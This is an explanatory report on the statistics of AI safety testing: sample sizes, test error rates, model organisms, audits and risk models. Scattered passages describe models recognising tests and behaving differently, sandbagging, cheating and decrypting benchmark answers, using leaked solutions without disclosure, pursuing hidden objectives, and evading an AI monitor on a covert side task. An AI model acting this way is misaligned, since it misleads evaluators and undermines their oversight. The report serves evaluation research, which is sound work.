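Test designers often write many prompts from a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse similar versions too, so each additional version adds less evidence than a new request would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 2 percent instead of 0.57 percent. Kaur warns that this shortcut is rough and recommends a statistical model of the clusters when the correlation matters.

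Answers to the same prompt are also correlated. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2, for which testers collected five answers to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts (1.2 percent) led to at least one answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The report does not give the total number of such answers, so readers cannot calculate what percentage of all answers they made up.

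In an adaptive red-teaming campaign, an expert chooses each prompt based on the previous answers. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. To get another independent trial, the developer has to start again, for example with a different expert who has not seen the earlier results.

The correlation is strongest when a model detects that it is being tested. Suppose half of dangerous models detect the test and behave well on every prompt. The likelihood ratio for a clean run could then never fall below 0.5, however many prompts the test included. In the running example, the probability of danger would never fall below 5.3 percent, so no clean run could justify release.

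Many tests are easy to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every category of traditional test, the model classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. However, a model that can recognize a test may still behave as it would in real use.

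### Inputs unlike those tested

A clean test result puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for inputs like those in the test. If a model gives harmful answers only to a kind of request that the testers left out, it will always produce a clean result, however often real users make requests of that kind.

Kaur compared two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real messages. This shows the test sets don't represent ordinary use. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

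Even small differences in wording can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. One request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but its most effective rewording had a 19 percent chance.

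They also found that testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. When they took the one answer that Llama-3.1-8B generates without random sampling, 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent got at least one harmful answer. Some of the additional cases could be grading errors, since a grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag about 63 percent of requests at least once.

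Evaluators can make test inputs more realistic by taking them from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Common requests then appear in the test about as often as they do in practice. GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

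The researchers compared these simulations with what happened after several releases. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before did so in 7.

But one forecast for GPT-5.4 was far too low. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software environments, not from changes in what users asked. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough if the model's tools behave differently in the test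 than in real use.

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They put the upper limit on the rate of any such behavior at about 1 in 35,000, while the rule of three would give about 1 in 230,000. Their limit is higher because they assumed only that the search would notice any behavior that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten undiscovered kinds. Under those assumptions, they can confidently rule out only behaviors common enough to appear about 20 times on average in a sample this size. Their evidence that the search is this sensitive is limited to one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, which the method would have found before GPT-5.1's release.

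Past conversations also contain few examples of uses that only a more capable model makes possible. And a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers who build software for aircraft have a similar problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system that should have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy of a system that just met this standard would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

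Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could predict reliability from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing could not establish such high reliability.

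A clean test record is weak evidence about a much longer period of use. Suppose someone initially considers every harm rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n will also be clean is only about 50 percent. After a million clean prompts, there would still be about an even chance of at least one failure in the next million, which users of a popular model could send within minutes.

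Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run many prompts at once instead of waiting for years of flights. Butler and Finelli found that testing could establish very high reliability when a system rarely receives inputs and engineers can test it quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected time to the first failure would be about 1.3 years. But users send language models billions of queries a day. To bound the harm rate at one in a billion, a developer would need about 3 billion independent clean prompts.

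Later work on safety-critical software has not removed this limit. Bishop writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but that in practice the bound is too high for systems such as aircraft electronics. Developers can supplement tests with detailed safety analyses, but Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are extremely improbable are often wrong.

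### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test reveals more if it measures how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model would usually refuse. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability among many more prompts.

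Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the developer collected one answer to each prompt, the result would probably be clean. But the probabilities rise from 10^−4 to 10^−3 between the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000, so the size of the exponent falls by a quarter. The forecasting method assumes that it keeps falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

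| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.56 percent |
| 100,000 | 2.1 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 percent |

The forecast for a million prompts would be a serious warning, even though the test was clean. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities instead of to two points.

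Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method has not been shown to work at the scale of a real release, because the larger set of prompts was never more than a thousand times larger than the smaller one. They also assumed that prompts in use would come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers would not adapt to the model.

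Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the method fails consistently. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

A forecast that extrapolates from a small test to deployment can be too low for two reasons. The test may lack a rare kind of prompt that is especially likely to cause failures, so the trend describes only the other prompts. The highest failure probabilities may also rise faster than the assumed trend. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures follow the trend more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. But the training can only use the kinds of prompts the developer has collected,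 so it offers no assurance about a kind that nobody thought of.

These forecasts require the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt, and measuring it directly means asking the same question thousands of times. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct mathematically for the alteration. Their method requires 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester often could not use it. It also can't correct for unrealistic prompts or a poor grader.

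### More discriminating tests

Developers can also get more evidence from each trial by using a test that dangerous models usually fail and acceptable ones usually pass. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign produces no harm, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11. In the running example, that one result would lower the probability of danger from 10 to 1.2 percent. Getting as much evidence from individual prompts would take about 4,400 clean ones if dangerous models failed on 0.1 percent of prompts and acceptable models on 0.05 percent.

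If the campaign succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, the same result would lower the probability only to 6.9 percent. The developer can estimate the success rate for dangerous models by running the campaign on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous property.

Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite assessment, however discriminating, can rule out an adversary that changes its behavior only after certification. A stricter test alone does not help, so someone has to keep observing the system after its release.

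## Measuring how often the test itself is wrong

The developer in the running example has assumed that its test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Without these numbers, it could not know whether a pass should lower the probability of danger from 10 to 2.4 percent or barely change it.

AI evaluators seldom publish such numbers. Red-teaming reports usually give an attack success rate, or how often testers got harmful output from the model. As Kaur's examples show, this rate means little unless readers also know how often the same procedure succeeds against acceptable models.

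To measure how often its test is wrong, the developer needs some models it knows are dangerous and some it knows are acceptable. Doctors can find both sick and healthy patients, but AI researchers usually have to build their own examples.

### Positive and negative controls

Researchers can make a positive control by training a model to have the dangerous property. A negative control is a model known to lack that property. The share of positive controls that fail the test is an estimate of the test's sensitivity, and the share of negative controls that pass is an estimate of its specificity.

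Suppose the developer tests 20 positive controls and 18 fail the test. The estimated sensitivity is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 68 to 99 percent. The table compares this trial with smaller and larger ones, with the prior fixed at 10 percent and the specificity at 90 percent.

| Positive controls detected | 95 percent interval for sensitivity | Danger after a pass, at the estimate | Danger after a pass, at the lower end |
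|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55 to nearly 100 percent | 1.2 percent | 5.2 percent |
| 18 of 20 | 68 to 99 percent | 1.2 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 90 of 100 | 82 to 95 percent | 1.2 percent | 2.1 percent |

The decision threshold is 4.8 percent. With 20 controls, the developer can release a model that passes the test, even if the test's sensitivity is at the lower end of the interval. With 10 controls, the developer can't be as sure that it should release the model.

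The specificity is uncertain too. If 18 of 20 negative controls pass, its interval is also 68 to 99 percent. If both rates are at the lower ends of their intervals, the probability of danger after a pass is 4.9 percent. Both rates are unlikely to be that low at once, and a developer minimizing its expected loss should average over the plausible values instead of assuming the worst case. The worst case is more useful for deciding whether to build more controls.

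These intervals assume the controls are independent. If a team makes all 20 by training the same base model in the same way, a test that detects one will probably detect the others, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Testers can also create a positive control by telling an ordinary model to misbehave. Anthropic instructed Claude Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task during a longer job without making an AI monitor suspicious. The model succeeded unnoticed in 16 to 17 percent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25 percent when it could not. The monitor missed at least these shares of completed side tasks, because the percentages are based on all attempts, including those in which the model did not complete the side task.

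### Are the controls realistic?

Researchers often call purpose-built controls "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology labs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model should reliably show the target behavior, keep its general abilities and still produce natural output. Earlier studies routinely reported how often their models showed the behavior, but rarely whether training had damaged the models' knowledge or conversation. If it had, a test might detect the damage rather than the behavior, and then miss a dangerous model that works normally.

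Models with hidden abilities are especially hard to build. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models made to overlook difficult software vulnerabilities while still finding easy ones. Many did this, but none fully kept the ability to describe the difficult vulnerabilities accurately, partly because the original model could not find them reliably either and partly because the AI judge was strict. If a control model has really lost the skill, passing it does not count as a test error.

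*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses the problem of models that recognize tests. The paper's model puts a section sign (§) in its answers during evaluations. The researchers ran it on 16 sets of inputs, covering both tests and ordinary use, and scored its capability answers with and without the sign so that the sign would not affect the results. Someone developing a method for detecting test recognition could try the method on this model first, because the sign marks when the model recognized a test.

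Even a well-made control may be easier to detect than a naturally dangerous model. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias, and it can also affect the blood marker for multiple sclerosis described earlier. Suppose half of dangerous models are as obvious as the developer's controls, and the test catches 90 percent of that half but only 20 percent of the other. Its sensitivity in practice is then 55 percent. A model that passes has a 5.3 percent probability of being dangerous, and the developer should hold it back.

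Negative controls can also be too easy. Almost any hacking test will rate an old, weak model as safe, so testing a hundred such models would reveal little about false alarms. A better control would be a model that is excellent at ordinary programming but can't exploit security flaws.

### Blind trials

Testers who know a model is dangerous may search harder and interpret ambiguous answers as more sinister. In a blind trial, someone else mixes the positive and negative controls, and the testers must classify each model before they learn which kind it is.

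Marks and colleagues came close to measuring how often an audit is wrong in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. But every team investigated the same model, so the experiment could not measure how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

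*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study involving UK AISI, included both kinds of control. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training the models on a single correct example of the task brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes raised the scores of the honest models too, which could lead to false alarms. Five models are too few to estimate either error rate precisely, but a developer could repeat the design with more.

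### Checking results against later findings

A developer can also wait to see which models turn out to be dangerous and compare that with the test's verdicts. OpenAI did something similar when it compared its simulated conversations with real ones after release, but it was checking forecasts of how often models misbehaved rather than verdicts on whether they were dangerous.

The difficulty is that a test result usually affects how closely anyone looks afterwards. Suppose that investigators examine every model that fails but only one in ten of those that pass. Out of a thousand models in the running example, they would examine these:

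| | Dangerous | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 80 | 90 |
| Passed | 2 | 81 |

The test would appear to have a sensitivity of 98 percent (80 of 82) and a specificity of 47 percent (81 of 171), but the true figures are 80 and 90 percent. Doctors call this verification bias, which arises when patients with a suspicious scan get a biopsy and most others do not.

If the investigators picked the passing models at random, they could correct the error by counting each one ten times. But AI companies mostly learn about released models from incidents, which are not a random sample. A dangerous model may go unnoticed because nobody has misused it yet or because nobody traced the harm back to it. False alarms are even harder to discover, since nobody can observe whether a model is harmless in public use if it stays inside the company.

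### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Sometimes nobody can find out for certain which models were dangerous. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that statisticians can still estimate the error rates of two tests by running both on two groups, if the condition is more common in one group than in the other. They applied the method to skin tests for tuberculosis.

Suppose that evaluators run tests A and B on two groups of a thousand models, perhaps from developers with different training methods.

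| Result | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails both tests | 65 | 230 |
| Fails only A | 105 | 150 |
| Fails only B | 95 | 110 |
| Passes both tests | 735 | 510 |

The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of dangerous models in each group. The table contains six independent numbers, because the last entry in each column follows from the other three. If both tests fail dangerous models more often than acceptable ones, only one solution fits. In that solution, test A has a sensitivity of 0.80, test B has a sensitivity of 0.70, both have a specificity of 0.90, and dangerous models make up 10 and 40 percent of the two groups.

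The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both groups. It also requires the tests' errors to be independent given whether the model is actually dangerous, so that test B is no more likely to miss a dangerous model that test A missed than one that test A caught.

Test recognition would break this second requirement, and the problem could not be detected from the data. Suppose the groups contain 20 and 80 percent dangerous models, but half of the dangerous ones recognize both tests and then fail no more often than acceptable models do. The table would be the same, so Hui and Walter's method would still estimate test A's sensitivity at 0.80, although its true sensitivity would be 0.45. For a new model with a prior of 10 percent, the probability of danger after passing test A would be 6.4 percent instead of the 2.4 percent calculated from the estimated sensitivity.

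The method is therefore most useful for tests that work in very different ways, such as a set of hacking tasks and an examination of the model's internal activity. It also needs far more models than most evaluators have, and a thousand slight variants of one model would not meet that need.

### Why dangerous models pass

Testers may fail at elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do, because they write poor prompts, leave out useful tools or stop after too few attempts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators can often only send prompts and read the answers. Two of them, Apollo Research and UK AISI, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who can also fine-tune a model or inspect its internal activity have a better chance of finding hidden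 abilities. More time can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can rerun tests and find their own mistakes.

Conditions were somewhat better for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and used five tasks to study how much the model might speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its findings provide no evidence about whether the model would deliberately misbehave.

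Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities from outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a test question, the question never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who used the API got a refusal by default. If they counted the refusal as a failed task, they underestimated what the model could do without safeguards.

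A model can also pass a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can convert the 43 percent into a sensitivity.

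It is hard even to measure how often models recognize that they are being tested. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than recent models had, while data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.1, the model spent many simulated months supporting a dependent user. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example".

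The more useful experiment is to change what a model believes about being tested and see whether it behaves differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57 to 53 percent. If a model failed the test by cheating at least once in ten independent runs, Fable 5.2 would fail 98 percent of the time without the line and 52 percent of the time with it. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

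Models could also underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic used an AI grader to rate 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1's biology and cyber evaluations for sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. This result puts an upper limit on the share of transcripts with sandbagging of about 0.4 percent if the grader detects every case, or about 1.9 percent if it detects only one in five. Anthropic gives no detection rate with this result, but running the grader on transcripts from a model built to sandbag would provide one.

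A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats the error from sandbagging as unmeasurable. It relies instead on controls that work regardless of the model's abilities, such as checks on the code the model produces. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and may recognize tests more often than it believes.

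### Why acceptable models fail

A test can raise a false alarm if its tasks are easier than the real ones. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training could run influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models.

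Leaked answers can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that this happens when test questions resemble a model's training data. Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Correcting for leaks that Anthropic had first missed changed the scores very little. In the multi-agent version of the test, the model still solved 8 of 11 affected problems when Anthropic reran them with the leaks removed, so its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Decrypting the answers is weak evidence of a model's skill at searching, but it is evidence of a different ability that evaluators may care about.

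Evaluators can't rely on the model to disclose a leaked solution. When the files for a coding task already contained the solution, Mythos 5.1 used it without disclosing this 70.1 percent of the time.

A model can sometimes behave worse when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 complied with a request even though its internal activity suggested that it thought the scenario was fake and meant to test whether it would refuse. The model might have refused if it had believed the request was real.

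Errors can also come from the person or system doing the scoring. Companies use AI guards to block an agent's unsafe actions, and evaluators check the guards against labeled examples. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for superficial clues that reveal the labels. In recordings of agents working on Linux machines, the attacks tended to use shorter commands. Average command length alone distinguished attacks from other recordings with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 across 576 recordings. In another dataset, a tag marking outside content appeared in all 352 unsafe steps and in 37 percent of the safe ones.

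A clue that predicts the labels may still be harmless if the guard doesn't use it. To find out whether it does, Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 64 steps, half of them safe, and changed only the wording of the tag or the names of the tools. They ran each version three times and included a control that changed only the spacing. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guard, rewording the tag reduced blocking by 8.3 percentage points, and disguising the tool names increased it by 11.5. The guard still blocked every unsafe step, so only false alarms changed. Among the safe steps alone, the false-alarm rate fell by about 17 points with the reworded tag and rose by about 23 with the disguised tool names.

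The same edits had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one guard's error rates apply to another, or that they will stay the same when the formatting changes. No one independently checked that the edits preserved each step's meaning, so some of Haiku's new decisions may have been reasonable.

### When sensitivity depends on the level of danger

A single figure for sensitivity treats all dangerous models alike, although a test should catch a model far above a capability threshold more easily than one just over it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built an early formal model of this. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate *r* at each point on it. Evaluators report the highest level they detect, which is a lower bound on the true level. If *r* is constant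 above the threshold, the probability of detecting that a model has crossed it is:

1 − e^(−*r* × (true level − threshold))

Suppose the threshold is at level 6. The table compares thorough tests (*r* = 1) with sparse ones (*r* = 0.2).

| True level of the model | Thorough tests | Sparse tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 39 percent | 10 percent |
| 7 | 63 percent | 18 percent |
| 9 | 95 percent | 45 percent |

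Even thorough tests will probably miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold. If *r* is 1 along the whole scale, the highest level evaluators detect is on average about one level too low. A developer could allow for this by setting the threshold for action below the level that worries it.

As models improve, they reach parts of the scale that few tests cover, and the estimates fall further behind. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that competition between AI companies can prevent this investment or stop anyone from acting on the results.

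They assume that tests never detect an ability that a system lacks, so their model leaves out false alarms from leaked answers and easy tasks. Kaur's later formulas include false alarms but treat all dangerous models alike. Neither approach provides actual detection rates, which evaluators could estimate by building positive controls at several levels of danger.

Evaluators have already run out of difficult tests for some models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

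## Turning test scores into calibrated probabilities of harm

A model that completes 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks is more capable than one that completes 20 percent, but neither score is a probability of harm. To turn a score into a probability, somebody has to estimate what people would do with the model after its release and how much damage would follow.

### The chain from a score to harm

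In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a version of the expected-harm formula described earlier, with four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. To calculate the probability of success, they divide an attack into steps and estimate the probability that each step works if the earlier ones did. A more capable model may make a step easier, let attackers work faster or attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

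For cyberattacks, past incidents and reports from police and security companies give a rough baseline for all four quantities without AI. But there is little data on how much an AI system with a given benchmark score changes them, so experts have to estimate the change. For biological attacks, a few trials have measured how much AI helps people with laboratory work, but there is no such baseline.

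Murray and colleagues ask for a range for each quantity. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the expected harm each time. This can turn a test score into a probability that the model is dangerous. For example, if a developer considers more than $1 billion of extra harm a year intolerable, and 6 percent of the simulated totals exceed that limit, the probability is 6 percent.

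### Expert estimates

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot on one step of such a chain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, criminals use targeted emails to get into a large company's systems, install malware and steal data or money. The pilot covered only the malware step, which professional forecasters had estimated would succeed 25 percent of the time without AI.

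Security experts then looked at five of the 40 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve puzzles up to that difficulty. They put it at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were asked.

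The experts worked in two groups, whose final estimates for the second-hardest puzzle were 55 to 60 percent and 33 percent. The group with the higher estimates thought a model that could solve this puzzle would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other group thought writing real malware is much messier than solving isolated puzzles. Adding more puzzles to the benchmark would not settle this disagreement, so Murray and colleagues recommend tests that are closer to real attacks.

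*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios. For just one of these, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, each expert made about 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each. Of the 43 experts approached, nine agreed to take part. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts.

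The simulated experts passed some basic checks. Their estimates of risk generally rose with the AI's capability and changed sensibly when attackers or defenders became stronger. In the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and their estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts'. They also sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could do everything a weaker model could and solve harder tasks as well.

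Even close agreement would not show that either group was right, because nobody knows the true values. The baseline estimates are easier to check. When the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, the expert reviewing them objected to all three.

### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

Developers do not need experts to estimate every link in the chain. For example, they can use real conversations to estimate how often people make a given kind of request. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. They recommend multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by that kind's share of real queries.

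The table does this for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using shares from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The last column is recalculated because the paper's figures for violence and sexual content do not match its formula.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share of real queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2 percent | 0.05 percent | 1.1 |
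| Hate | 4.9 percent | 0.14 percent | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4 percent | 0.79 percent | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2 percent | 5.93 percent | 901 |

The model's failure rate for sexual content is about seven times its rate for self-harm, but it would produce about 800 times as many failures involving sexual content as failures involving self-harm.

Potential harm also depends on the number of users. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude.

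Weighting by frequency alone would make requests for help with a biological weapon look unimportant, because hardly anyone makes them. A developer also has to include severity. Yu and colleagues do this for copyright claims against a medium-sized platform using GPT-4 Turbo:

0.6 percent failure rate × 1 percent of queries × 0.2 percent of failures leading to a lawsuit × 3.6 million queries a year × $31,591 in damages = about $14,000 a year

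The damages figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, so it is close to a typical award. Expected loss depends on the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can make much higher. The paper's high-severity case, two standard deviations above the typical one, is $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the expected liability is about $175,000 a year.

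### Measuring how much AI helps

Uplift studies can replace some of the experts' guesses with measurements. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one so far in a physical laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

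Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

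The trial was more informative about partial progress. A larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone building a risk model should use this interval rather than the result of "no significant difference", which readers could easily mistake for proof that AI gave no help.

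AI helped much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, although it did not improve their long written answers about virology. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, so a risk model that multiplied a probability by 4.16 would overstate the effect.

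Novices' lack of hands-on skill, which text cannot easily teach, may not fully explain the weaker laboratory results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. A 2026 model gave more accurate advice, so the trial may understate how much current models would help. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the people without AI kept human cells alive over several generations, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for novices.

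The trial also provides little evidence about people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university-level biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Studies like this are too slow to run before every release. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. For releases that a company can reverse, the researcher recommends running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests used for each release.

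Developers can run smaller studies themselves. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compared how well its model Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a virus. The study involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection used it as one input to its risk assessment, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the study as a safety test that Beam passed.

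### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

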